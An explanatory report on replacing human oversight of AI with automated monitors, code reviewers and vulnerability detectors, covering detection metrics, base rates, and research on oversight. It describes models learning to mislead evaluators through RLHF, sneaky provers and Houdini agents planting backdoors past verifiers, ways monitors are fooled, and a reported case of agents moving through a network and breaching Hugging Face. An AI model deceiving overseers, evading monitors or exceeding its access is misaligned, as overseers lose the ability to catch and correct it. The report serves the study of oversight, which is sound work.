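# Monitors, anomaly detectors and lie detectors as substitutes for human oversight of AI

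## Why human review runs short and what a detector must do instead

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means people judging what an AI system produces and stopping it when it does something harmful. This is getting harder because AI systems now produce more than people can read and, in some fields, work that people cannot reliably judge. One proposed remedy is to give part of the job to detectors, which are automated systems that score an output, an action or an internal state for a specified kind of failure. Some detectors search program code for security holes. Others, called monitors, are usually language models that read what another model does or writes and flag misbehaviour. Lie detectors look for statements that a model makes but believes are false, and anomaly detectors look for unusual patterns in the numbers inside the network. The model being observed is called the subject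 model.

People oversee AI at two points. The first is during training, when the model learns from their judgements. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a sample of outputs, developers train a second model (the reward model) to imitate those ratings, and the language model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If the raters keep making the same mistake, training rewards outputs that reflect it, and the model keeps producing such outputs after training.

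After a model's release, oversight is meant to catch harmful actions. This matters most for agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools. A person can approve an agent's action before it happens, stop a run partway or read the logs later. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts audits before deployment, monitoring during use and incident investigations as oversight. It expects the quality of oversight to determine how far people can trust systems that work alone for long periods.

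### More work than people can read

The shortage of reviewers is clearest in software, because companies keep records of who reviewed each change. A programmer who wants to change a shared codebase opens a pull request, which a colleague customarily reads before the change is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this process at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

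The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold from its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mostly by using AI to review code. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a human review that included at least one written comment also fell, from about 39% to about 21%. Each month, the median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comments as before.

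Nothing visibly broke. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, and bug fixes did not pile up after AI-authored changes. He and colleagues do not conclude that the lost human review had little value, since reversals and quick fixes miss slow-moving defects and code that becomes hard to maintain. The evidence also comes from a single company that was unusually keen on AI and had no cap on its AI spending. Still, machines replaced human reviewers there after the queue grew long, without anyone needing to decide that they should do so across the board.

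### Work that people cannot judge

More reviewers would fix a shortage of reading time, but they would not help when a reviewer reads the work and misjudges it. Trębacz (2025) gives a small example from OpenAI in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. An AI reviewer there comments on every internal pull request, and several times she thought a comment on her own code was mistaken and found only after an hour of digging that it was right.

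A worse possibility is that training on human approval makes errors harder to see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing people's judgements of two small models' output before and after RLHF. One model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and 35 evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct. The other model wrote short programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests.

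After the training, the models were more convincing but barely more correct. In the story task, with a reward model built for that task, people accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it. For programs, the figure rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. After training, wrong programs tended to pass the few tests that the students wrote, and their tangled structure made them hard to follow. The evaluators did worse on these programs even though they spent slightly longer on them.

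For a while this was the standard citation for the danger. Then Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and reported serious problems in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training software had cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in 86–88% of cases, and the reward model never saw the story. Under those conditions, a model can learn only to sound right. When the three gave both models the full story and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of stagnating while reward increased.

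The re-examination covered only one of the three experimental settings, and Chandna, Fluri and Carroll did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They also accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) makes that case for models trained on user feedback, where the incentive is to manipulate the people most vulnerable to it. The incentive is real, but the 24-point jump is a poor guide to how strongly it affects models in ordinary training.

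On at least one fact-checking task, people working without AI help are already less accurate than an AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, with free use of the web. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, while an AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time.

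### Better judges or fewer cases

Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for supervision of AI that stays accurate when the work is too plentiful or too hard for unaided people to judge. Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight" for the hard cases because "scalable" can also mean getting through a large number of inputs. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem as accurate training supervision for increasingly powerful models, and its example involves both volume and difficulty. A developer wants to train a model to decide which laws a company has broken, given hundreds of pages of records. An expert could read them all, but it would be absurdly expensive to do so for a single training label.

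Some proposed solutions make the judge better. In debate, two AI models argue for different answers in front of a weaker judge, who can follow the dispute but could not solve the problem alone. The theory behind debate assumes that one debater argues for the truth. Guan and colleagues drop that assumption by resetting the model between questions, which is impossible with a human witness. The checker saves a snapshot of the model, asks it about one piece of its work, then restores the snapshot and asks about another piece. The restored model has no memory of the earlier question, so it cannot adjust one answer to fit the other. In a first test, an image classifier stood in for human judgement. The checker consulted it about 76 times in a typical run, while doing the largest computation directly would have taken some 67 million consultations. The method's guarantee holds only for computations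 that can tolerate a few wrong answers along the way.

A detector does something else. It leaves the reviewer's ability where it was and changes which cases the reviewer sees.

Jain and colleagues tried both approaches on the same sentences. They ran the AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured confidence as the share of runs that agreed with it. They kept the AI's verdict where confidence was above 0.62 and sent the other 280 sentences to people. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Overall accuracy was 89.3%, higher than either the AI or people achieved alone. When the researchers also gave people the search results and quotations the AI had found, but not its verdict, accuracy rose to 91.3%.

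Showing people the AI's verdict and confidence made them lean on it too much. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the same concern about help that comes with a persuasive explanation, since a rater who always defers adds nothing. The benefit of the evidence also faded as raters gained practice, so a design that works in a first session may not keep working.

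Sorting left the other 1,638 sentences without human review. The published percentages imply that the AI got about 125 of them wrong, which the overall figure does not show. Sorting still did better than asking people to rate everything, but the system replaced human judgement on 85% of the sentences.

### What a detector reads and how to score it

Besides outputs and actions, a detector can use the subject model's chain of thought and its activations. The chain of thought is the reasoning text that many models write before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, argues that this text offers a chance to spot an intent to misbehave, but warns that some misbehaviour gets past such checks and that the opportunity may not last. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict a specified property of a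 model's behaviour from what the monitor can observe. Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes internally while processing an input. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on activations, for instance to separate true statements from false ones.

Developing a detector requires examples of failures, and known failures are scarce. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a fault, and test detectors on them. Nearly every detector raises the question of whether success on a model organism carries over to faults that nobody planted. Wen and colleagues tried a probing method that had reached an almost perfect score on a model organism trained to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appeared. On their own model, whose faults had arisen in RLHF, it did little better than guessing. This result is a reason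 for caution about model organisms, but the truncated training data complicates the comparison, because a model that never saw the whole problem may contain no internal sign that its answer is wrong.

Most detectors produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which a case is flagged. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Wen and colleagues use "false positive" in the opposite sense, to mean a wrong answer that a person accepts, which is a missed failure in the terms used here.

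Accuracy is nearly useless when failures are rare. If ten actions in a million are harmful, a detector that never flags anything is right 99.999% of the time. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the TPR with the true negative rate, the share of harmless cases that the detector does not flag. A detector that never flags anything then gets 0.5, the same as chance. AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe in the last example had an AUROC of 0.993 on the model organism.

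### Triage, replacement and assurance

How good these numbers need to be depends on what happens after a flag, or after no flag.

In triage, the detector chooses which cases people review. This is the use that best tolerates a detector's errors. If reviewers can read only one case in a thousand, even a mediocre detector beats picking at random. A false alarm takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, and a missed failure would probably have gone unread anyway. But triage still depends on how people respond to an alert. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, 2026, which responders traced to AI agents using an improvised message board to move through a network. On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform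 that hosts AI models. Triage also becomes less safe if people stop checking the cases the detector doesn't flag, and Trębacz already sees developers at OpenAI beginning to treat the AI reviewer's approval as verification.

When a detector replaces human reviewers, its verdict is the decision, and nobody checks its errors before they take effect. A missed failure goes through, and a false alarm blocks useful work or, in training, punishes a good answer. The detector therefore has to be at least as good as the people it replaces on the cases it decides, and a good average can hide cases where it is worse. The AI fact-checker beat people by more than 12 points overall but lost to them by almost 11 on the sentences where it was unsure. Sorting by confidence worked because the fact-checker's low confidence identified those sentences, so it would not help with a detector that is confident when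 it is wrong.

A detector must meet a still higher standard when it is used for assurance, where people treat its silence as evidence that a system is safe, perhaps in deciding whether to release it. Suppose that before testing there is a 20% chance that a model has some hidden fault, and that the detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. If it stays silent, the chance of a fault drops to about 2.6%. But if the TPR for this particular fault is only 30%, because the fault looks unlike anything the developers tested on, the chance drops only to about 16%. Someone who sees only the detector's silence can't tell which case they are in. Triage can work without an exact TPR, but assurance depends on knowing it, even for faults nobody has seen yet, possibly in a model that is trying to pass the test.

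That number is hard to obtain. GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, describes in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* how OpenAI and Anthropic estimate it. The companies construct records of harmful actions that a misaligned agent might take and check whether their monitors flag them. Anthropic publishes how often the monitors flag these records, but not how often the records pass later filters and reach a human reviewer. GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot judge from the published figures how well either company's monitoring works overall.

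### A million actions a day

Even in triage, the most lenient of these uses, a detector with impressive scores can be unusable because of the base rate, meaning how common failures are.

Suppose a company's agents perform 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and its detector has a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1%. The detector catches nearly all of the harmful actions, but it also flags about 10,000 harmless ones. At five minutes per flag, each day's review takes about 834 hours, which is a full day's work for more than a hundred people. If the FPR falls to 0.01% and nothing else changes, one or two people can review the flags.

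| | FPR 1% | FPR 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions flagged | about 10 | about 10 |
| Harmless actions flagged | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| Total flags per day | about 10,010 | about 110 |
| Review time per day | about 834 hours | about 9 hours |
| Review time per real failure found | about 84 hours | about 55 minutes |

Whether it is worth spending 84 hours to find one real failure depends on the failure. Trębacz proposes a test for comments on code that also applies here: a flag is worth raising if the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the effort of checking it plus the harm of being wrong. Spending 84 hours is unreasonable for a typo in a log message but justified for an agent copying itself out of the company's network. The 84-hour estimate also holds only if a reviewer who has just dismissed a thousand false alarms recognises the real one in five minutes, and the silent approvals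 that He and colleagues counted give reason to doubt that.

The headline measures barely reflect the difference between the two columns. Balanced accuracy rises only from 99% to 99.5% while the workload shrinks by a factor of 90, and AUROC can miss the difference altogether. A detector that ranks every harmful action above 99% of the harmless ones and below the remaining 1% has an AUROC of 0.99, but it cannot catch a single harmful action without also flagging 10,000 harmless ones. A detector that ranks 98% of harmful actions above every harmless action and scores the other 2% at random has the same AUROC, yet with the right threshold it catches 98% of the harmful actions with no false alarms. The deciding measure is the TPR at an FPR low enough for the available reviewers to keep up with, on data that resemble the real traffic.

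Real monitoring can run at rates like those in the right-hand column. IT Brief UK, a trade publication, reports OpenAI's account of monitoring tens of millions of its coding agents' sessions over five months. About 1,000 sessions triggered a moderate-severity alert, many of them planted by OpenAI's testers, and no real session reached the highest level. That is less than one alert per 10,000 sessions, or about seven a day, which a small team can read. The low count is equally consistent with agents that rarely misbehave and with a detector that has a low TPR. OpenAI adds that the monitor flagged every interaction employees had reported on their own, but those are failures people noticed without it.

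## Automated code reviewers and vulnerability detectors

Code suits automated oversight better than most kinds of work, because running a program can often show whether a suspected problem is real. Automated reviewers comment on a code change before a developer merges it. Vulnerability detectors search existing software for flaws that an attacker could exploit. By 2026, general-purpose language models were doing both jobs.

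### From a code change to a comment

The simplest automated reviewer receives only the diff, which lists the lines that a change adds and removes. Reviewing only the diff is quick, but a line that looks harmless there can break something in another file. At OpenAI, Trębacz and her team gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code. It caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than with the diff alone. Training a model specifically for code review improved the results further.

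Suppose a change makes a function return nothing when a customer record is missing. An automated reviewer that sees only the diff can't tell whether the rest of the program handles that. With access to the repository, it can find every call to the function, identify one that assumes a record always exists, and write a short test that requests a missing customer. If the program crashes, the reviewer can report a demonstrated bug. If nothing goes wrong, it can drop the warning before anyone has to read it.

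Trębacz's team argues that this kind of checking can take less computation than writing the code, because writing a correct change may take a wide search, while showing that a change is wrong takes a specific guess and a test. The team tested its reviewer on problems that people had already confirmed, and it found a large share of the serious ones with a small fraction of the computation that the code generator had used. The test could not include problems that nobody had noticed. When the team cut the reviewer's computation, its performance fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code.

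The reviewer then has to report its findings in a form developers can use. In OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, a guide for companies building their own reviewer, the model is prompted to look for problems with correctness, performance, security and maintainability, among other things. It returns them in a fixed format, and a script posts each one as a comment beside the relevant line.

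Searching for vulnerabilities follows the same steps on a larger scale. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* describes a search through the kernel's more than 40 million lines of code. AI agents picked out the parts that matter for security, scanned them, and found more than 2,300 candidate flaws within 12 hours. Other agents wrote a small program for each candidate to trigger it, and this worked for 1,724 of them. OpenAI then ranked the results and removed duplicates and false positives, leaving 948 distinct flaws that would let someone gain privileges they should not have. Its researchers reviewed all the exploits and patches before contacting the kernel's maintainers. The computation cost about $1.21 million.

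OpenAI reported these figures for its own unreleased model, but a working exploit is much stronger evidence than a model's assessment. Running code to test suspected flaws removes many false alarms but doesn't find flaws that the scan missed.

### Catching more or crying wolf less

Software researchers usually call the true positive rate "recall" and report it alongside precision, the share of flags that are correct. A reviewer told to list everything suspicious will have higher recall and lower precision than one told to report only serious, certain bugs. OpenAI knowingly gave up some recall in the reviewer it deployed, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms.

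A formula makes Trębacz's test for raising a flag exact. Let p be the probability that the comment is right, S the cost that a correct comment saves, V the cost of checking it and F the harm from a false alarm. The comment is worth making if

p × S − V − (1 − p) × F > 0, or equivalently p > (V + F) / (S + F).

If checking a warning takes 20 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 40, a bug that would waste ten hours is worth reporting when it is just over 9% likely to be real. For a bug that would waste one hour, the reviewer should be at least 60% sure. A far lower probability is enough for a backdoor in a critical system, which could do vastly more damage.

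Trębacz's team makes a related distinction between automated checks used in deployment and those used in training. A check that scores code during training can be over-sensitive, since no developer has to read its false alarms. The team warns that one verifier used for both purposes may fail at both.

In deployment, OpenAI's reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, the company's coding agent. Authors change their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. These figures roughly indicate the reviewer's precision but not its recall. Even precision is hard to measure. Trębacz said in a talk that the experienced engineers OpenAI hired to rate comments struggled to judge comments on code they did not maintain.

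False alarms are easier to measure in a test with known answers. In *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection*, Wang (2026) had three copies of the language model DeepSeek-V3 examine short functions, one for code structure, one for security and one for debugging. A smaller model from another developer, Qwen3-8B, then read the code and all three reports and could overrule them. The 262 functions came from a synthetic test collection, and 132 contained a known flaw while 130 were patched versions.

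| Detector | Real flaws flagged | Harmless functions flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cppcheck, a rule-based tool | 132 of 132 | 130 of 130 | 0.50 |
| One DeepSeek-V3 model | 132 of 132 | about 106 of 130 | 0.59 |
| Three DeepSeek-V3 models | 132 of 132 | 119 of 130 | 0.54 |
| Three models and the verifier | 132 of 132 | 78 of 130 | 0.70 |

Cppcheck achieved perfect recall by flagging everything, so perfect recall means little here. Adding two more experts increased false alarms. The verifier removed 41 of them without losing a real flaw, but the system still flagged 60% of the harmless functions. In ordinary code, where flaws are much rarer than in this test, false alarms would far outnumber its correct flags.

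The false-alarm rate also depended heavily on the kind of flaw. For null-pointer bugs, where the repair usually adds a visible check, the system wrongly flagged one in nine harmless functions. For use-after-free bugs, in which a program uses memory it has already released, it flagged all seven harmless functions. A repaired function can look almost the same as the broken one in these cases. None of Wang's models ran the code, which probably explains part of the gap between these results and those of the kernel search.

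### Human reviewers and machine critics

OpenAI compared human reviewers with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code. To train it, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug, checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI used these rankings as the human feedback for ordinary RLHF.

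Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On errors ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred the model's critique to the human one 63% of the time. The human reviews were shorter, and the reviewers sometimes did not know the programming library used in the code. McAleese and colleagues expect some people could beat the models, but the reviewers were contractors typical of those who produced ChatGPT's training data.

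The models also reported more imaginary bugs than people did. When a human reviewer edited or deleted comments in the critic's draft, the team caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false claims. The critic also worked as a filter outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless", and where it reported a problem, they asked people to review the answer again with the critique in hand. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers agreed that the critique had found a serious problem. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% were judged to have a problem that serious. The two rates are not directly comparable because the critic had selected the answers in the first group, but triage requires this kind of selection.

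By 2026, evaluations had moved from code snippets to real software, and much of the evidence came from companies describing their own models. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives security researchers access to its frontier models. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports an analysis of the project's public results by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. By November 2, the project had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. A public ledger listed 7,349 of them, made up of 5,276 validated flaws, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Only 217 were publicly fixed.

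Anthropic claims a "true positive rate" of 94.2%, meaning the share of findings that are real, or precision. Garrity questions how this figure treats duplicates. In the ledger, about 94% of entries are valid if duplicates count as real findings and 72% if they do not. A developer who has to read every report would care about the lower number. Precision can be much lower for a single project. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, analysed 34 of the reports he received through Glasswing and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities.

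People have to check what these tools find. Anthropic said in October that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, and called human validation the bottleneck. GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw findings down to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). According to *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (Zorz, 2026), a researcher at GitHub's security laboratory checks every report from its AI audits. When senders skip this step, maintainers have to do it. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* describes how curl closed its bug bounty after a flood of poor reports, some AI-generated, and how Google stopped accepting submissions to its open-source reward programme on October 1, 2026.

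Models now do much of the searching, but people still decide which findings to act on. In these projects, the detectors have given people more judging to do.

### Flaws that someone meant to hide

Nearly all of these results concern accidental flaws. Programmers don't make mistakes with the reviewer in mind, so a reviewer that catches 95% of mistakes should miss about one in twenty similar ones in future. But someone who plants a flaw wants the reviewer to miss it, and the better they know the reviewer's weaknesses, the less well the 95% figure predicts the chance of catching it.

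A mild version of this effect appeared in the CriticGPT study. Contractors were asked to insert bugs that a critic sometimes missed, which made the bugs noticeably harder for both the critic and the researchers to find. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* also warns that the inserted bugs differ a good deal from the errors that models make naturally. Because people wrote them, they are not necessarily a good imitation of sabotage by a capable model either.

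Mathematics offers cleaner evidence that an accurate verifier can still be easy to fool. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studied verifiers that compare a model's answer with the known correct one. It first measured each verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of answers, then used the verifiers to reward a model during training. Some verifiers trained specifically for the task scored higher on the fixed set than off-the-shelf models but were easier to fool during training, when the model learned to produce patterns that earned a high reward without a correct answer. In separate tests, meaningless patterns easily fooled every verifier that wrote out its reasoning, but verifiers that gave a direct verdict were much harder to fool.

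If ordinary accuracy does not guarantee robustness, developers can try to train for robustness directly by giving the detector an opponent.

### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, studied solutions to school mathematics problems. Rewarding a model only for correct answers made its solutions hard to follow. As training went on, contractors with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at checking them. The researchers therefore wanted solutions that a less capable checker could judge, whether a small model or a hurried person.

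The game has a verifier and a prover. The prover is a single language model that plays two roles, depending on its instructions.

| Player | What it produces | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful prover | A worked solution | A correct answer that the verifier finds convincing |
| Sneaky prover | A worked solution | A wrong answer that the verifier finds convincing |
| Verifier | A score for each solution | Scoring correct solutions above incorrect ones |

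Kirchner and colleagues define the goal with two conditions. Completeness means the helpful prover always solves the problem correctly and the verifier accepts its solution. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution from any prover of the same type. They prove that, in an idealised game where the verifier commits to a strategy and the prover makes its best reply, a stable outcome exists exactly when both conditions hold. This guarantee doesn't extend to real neural networks, so they look for an approximation in their experiment.

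For each problem, the prover writes a batch of solutions and the verifier scores them. When a solution scores above the batch average, the prover gains the difference if the solution suits its role (correct for the helpful prover, wrong for the sneaky one) and loses the same amount if it doesn't. The prover loses one point for every other solution. This reward departs from the theory because it ranks being convincing above being right or wrong as instructed. A reward closer to the theory worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that it led the two roles to adopt different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

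Training alternates between the verifier and the prover. In each round, the verifier restarts from its original weights and trains on a mixture of solutions from the untrained prover and the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The prover then restarts from its original weights and trains against the new verifier. The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions are as convincing as the helpful prover's correct ones. Only the growing collection of solutions carries over between rounds, so any lasting improvement in the verifier comes from training on more attempts to fool it.

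The verifier became harder to fool with each round, as the sneaky prover generally needed more training to find convincing wrong solutions. The researchers also trained separate attackers with three different reward schemes, and these took longer to succeed against later verifiers too. Robustness also depended on the verifier's size. After the initial round, no attacker beat a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power within the 8,000 training steps allowed. Two kinds of attacker could still beat a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's power until round four. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because a prover that resembles its verifier can more easily anticipate the verifier's mistakes.

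People also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's, though the second result comes from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws. The training that makes a verifier more robust therefore also produces a model that is good at making subtle errors. Developers could use that model to train other critics but would not want to release it.

The helpful prover wrote clearer solutions but solved only about 60% of the problems, against 80% for a model trained only to be correct, according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They propose letting one model solve the problem and training another to rewrite the solution in a form that is easy to check. In their experiment, this kept accuracy at 56.9%, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, while their version of the original game reached only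 22.3%. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to judge. *Prover-Verifier Games for AI Control* (2026) returns to code with a variant of the approach, in which a trained verifier with half a billion parameters detected backdoors as well as or better than an untrained one with seven billion.

The original game relies on problems with known answers. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a large program, so a verifier for code has to learn mainly from planted flaws. Kirchner and colleagues also concede they have no simple way to show that a verifier resists every possible sneaky prover.

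### A widening gap

How well a fixed level of oversight holds up as the opponent improves is a separate question. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied it through games between a Guard, which tries to detect misbehaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. They paired language models with each other in both roles and gave each model an Elo rating for each role, as chess organisations do for players. If the Guard has rating G and the Houdini has rating H, the Guard's chance of winning is

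1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400)).

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning, and a Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. This let them see how much a gain in general ability improved a model in each role.

In the code game, the Houdini inserts a backdoor into a short Python program. The Houdini wins if the program still passes the original tests, gives a wrong output on an input the Houdini has chosen, and gets past the Guard's inspection. More capable models were much better Houdinis but only slightly better Guards. The estimated chance of successful oversight fell as the gap in general ability widened, reaching 10.0% at a gap of 400 points. That estimate already assumes a chain of overseers, each checking a somewhat stronger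 model, wherever such a chain helps.

The 10% figure is an extrapolation from fitted lines. In the games the models actually played, even the strongest Houdinis won little more than half the time against the weakest Guards. More capable Houdinis did better because they more often wrote backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no better at deceiving the Guard. Once nearly every backdoor works, the Houdini's line should flatten unless models also become better at concealment. The fitted line does not flatten, so it may exaggerate the danger. On the other hand, the backdoors were simple, often obvious to people and confined to a single program, so the Guard's task was easier than inspecting a large codebase.

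Other kinds of oversight can also produce different results from the code game. When models judged debates about factual questions, greater capability helped the judges but gave the debaters almost no advantage. The estimated success rate at a 400-point gap was 51.7%, compared with 50% for a judge choosing at random. Engels and colleagues conclude that developers should look for forms of oversight in which extra ability helps the overseer more than its opponent.

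### Why better bug finders may not be better overseers

Models are getting better at finding vulnerabilities, which an overseer of code needs to do, so each new model should make a better overseer. In a comparison by OpenAI, its earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber developed 24 exploits for gaining extra privileges, while the newer model behind its kernel search developed 1,169. The argument is sound for accidental flaws in a fixed body of code, because the code does not improve along with the detector.

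As AI authors improve, developers have to choose which model should review the most capable one. Using an older model leaves the gap that Engels and colleagues measured, while using the same model avoids it but risks a version of what happened to Kirchner and colleagues' largest verifier. OpenAI uses Codex both to write code and to review it. Trębacz acknowledges that Codex might learn to write code that slips past its own review. Her team watches for this by comparing how often the reviewer raises useful issues in Codex's code and in human code, and so far has found it similarly effective on both. That is reasonable evidence about ordinary mistakes, but it would be weak evidence about rare, deliberate flaws, because a reviewer could miss all of them and still find the usual bugs at the usual rate.

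A reviewer can have advantages without being more intelligent, such as more computing time, access to the whole repository and the ability to run tests. These help most when the reviewer knows what a failure looks like. An exploit that gives an ordinary user control of the machine is plainly a failure. Tests are harder to write for a program that does something slightly different from what its user wanted, or for an experiment that a model has secretly designed to give a misleading result.

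Success also means different things for bug hunters and overseers. Finding 948 flaws in Linux is valuable even if thousands remain, but an overseer looking for one planted backdoor fails if it misses that backdoor, however many other flaws it finds.

Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that the security company Echo used Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 to search the same versions of three open-source projects for vulnerabilities. After removing duplicates, false positives and other unsuitable reports from 446 findings, Echo had 121 distinct potential issues. One issue appeared in all three models' results, 20 appeared in two, and 100 appeared in only one. On average, each model found about 39% of the 121 issues. Its share of all the real flaws may well be lower, since all three models probably missed some. Echo sells security products,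 and some of the potential issues may not be real, so the exact percentage is not very reliable. Still, a clean result from any one of these models would have been poor evidence that the code was safe.

Anthropic argues that hunting for individual vulnerabilities never guarantees security. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that the company used Claude to examine 25 open-source projects and found nearly 500 issues, including a conflict between settings that had gone unnoticed for 21 years. Anthropic recommends reducing the amount of code an attacker can reach. OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote access, let users who had not logged in reach 4,500 lines of experimental code for a feature that was off by default. After Anthropic reported this, the developers released a version that put about 20% of the program's code out of such users' reach.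 This protects against any flaws in the unreachable code, including those no detector has found.

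## Monitors that read an agent's actions and reasoning

A monitor reads the transcript of an agent's work and estimates whether the agent did something it should not have done. The transcript includes actions that a code reviewer doesn't see in the finished change, such as searching the web, running commands, opening files and reporting back to the user. If the agent is a reasoning model, the transcript can also include its chain of thought, so the monitor may see what the agent was planning.

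### From transcript to flag

In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues distinguish monitors by how much of the transcript they receive. An action-only monitor sees the agent's tool calls, the tools' replies and the final answer. A chain-of-thought monitor sees only the reasoning. An all-messages monitor, the kind OpenAI generally uses in practice, sees everything. The narrower kinds are mostly useful for measurement. The action-only monitor's score, for example, indicates how much oversight would remain if models stopped reasoning in readable text.

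In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gave agents an ordinary main task, such as finding an election result on Wikipedia, and a hidden side task. The monitor's prompt contained the main task but not the side task, along with an instruction on what to look for and the transcript. The monitor returned its estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that it should flag the run. METR then set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs. Such a threshold can be far from 0.5, and for one pairing of monitor and agent it was 0.12.

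Monitors that could read GPT-5's reasoning caught 80% of the runs in which it completed its side task, compared with 52% when METR hid the reasoning. (METR's opening summary gives a gain of more than 50 percentage points, but the detailed results show 28.) The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because METR had only summaries of its reasoning, or because the monitors already caught it very often without the summaries. METR used only six main tasks and nine side tasks, and most of the agents made little effort to be discreet.

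Weak monitors overlooked what the agent had done, while better ones often detected it but dismissed it as acceptable. For example, GPT-4o detected that an agent had downloaded and run a tool that looks for security holes, but concluded that this could be part of the main task. A monitor therefore needs information about what is normal for a task, and its prompt has to supply some of it. The prompts described in Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* each name one kind of failure and include a rubric for scoring its severity from 1 to 10. Condensing the sections of such a prompt harmed the scores less than deleting sections did, but this comparison is partly circular because the reference scores came from a similar process.

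Classifiers simpler than a language model can also serve as monitors. In *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, such classifiers beat language models at reading reasoning on six of nine tasks, and some used only the frequency of particular words. But they need labelled examples of the failure, while a language model can start from a written description.

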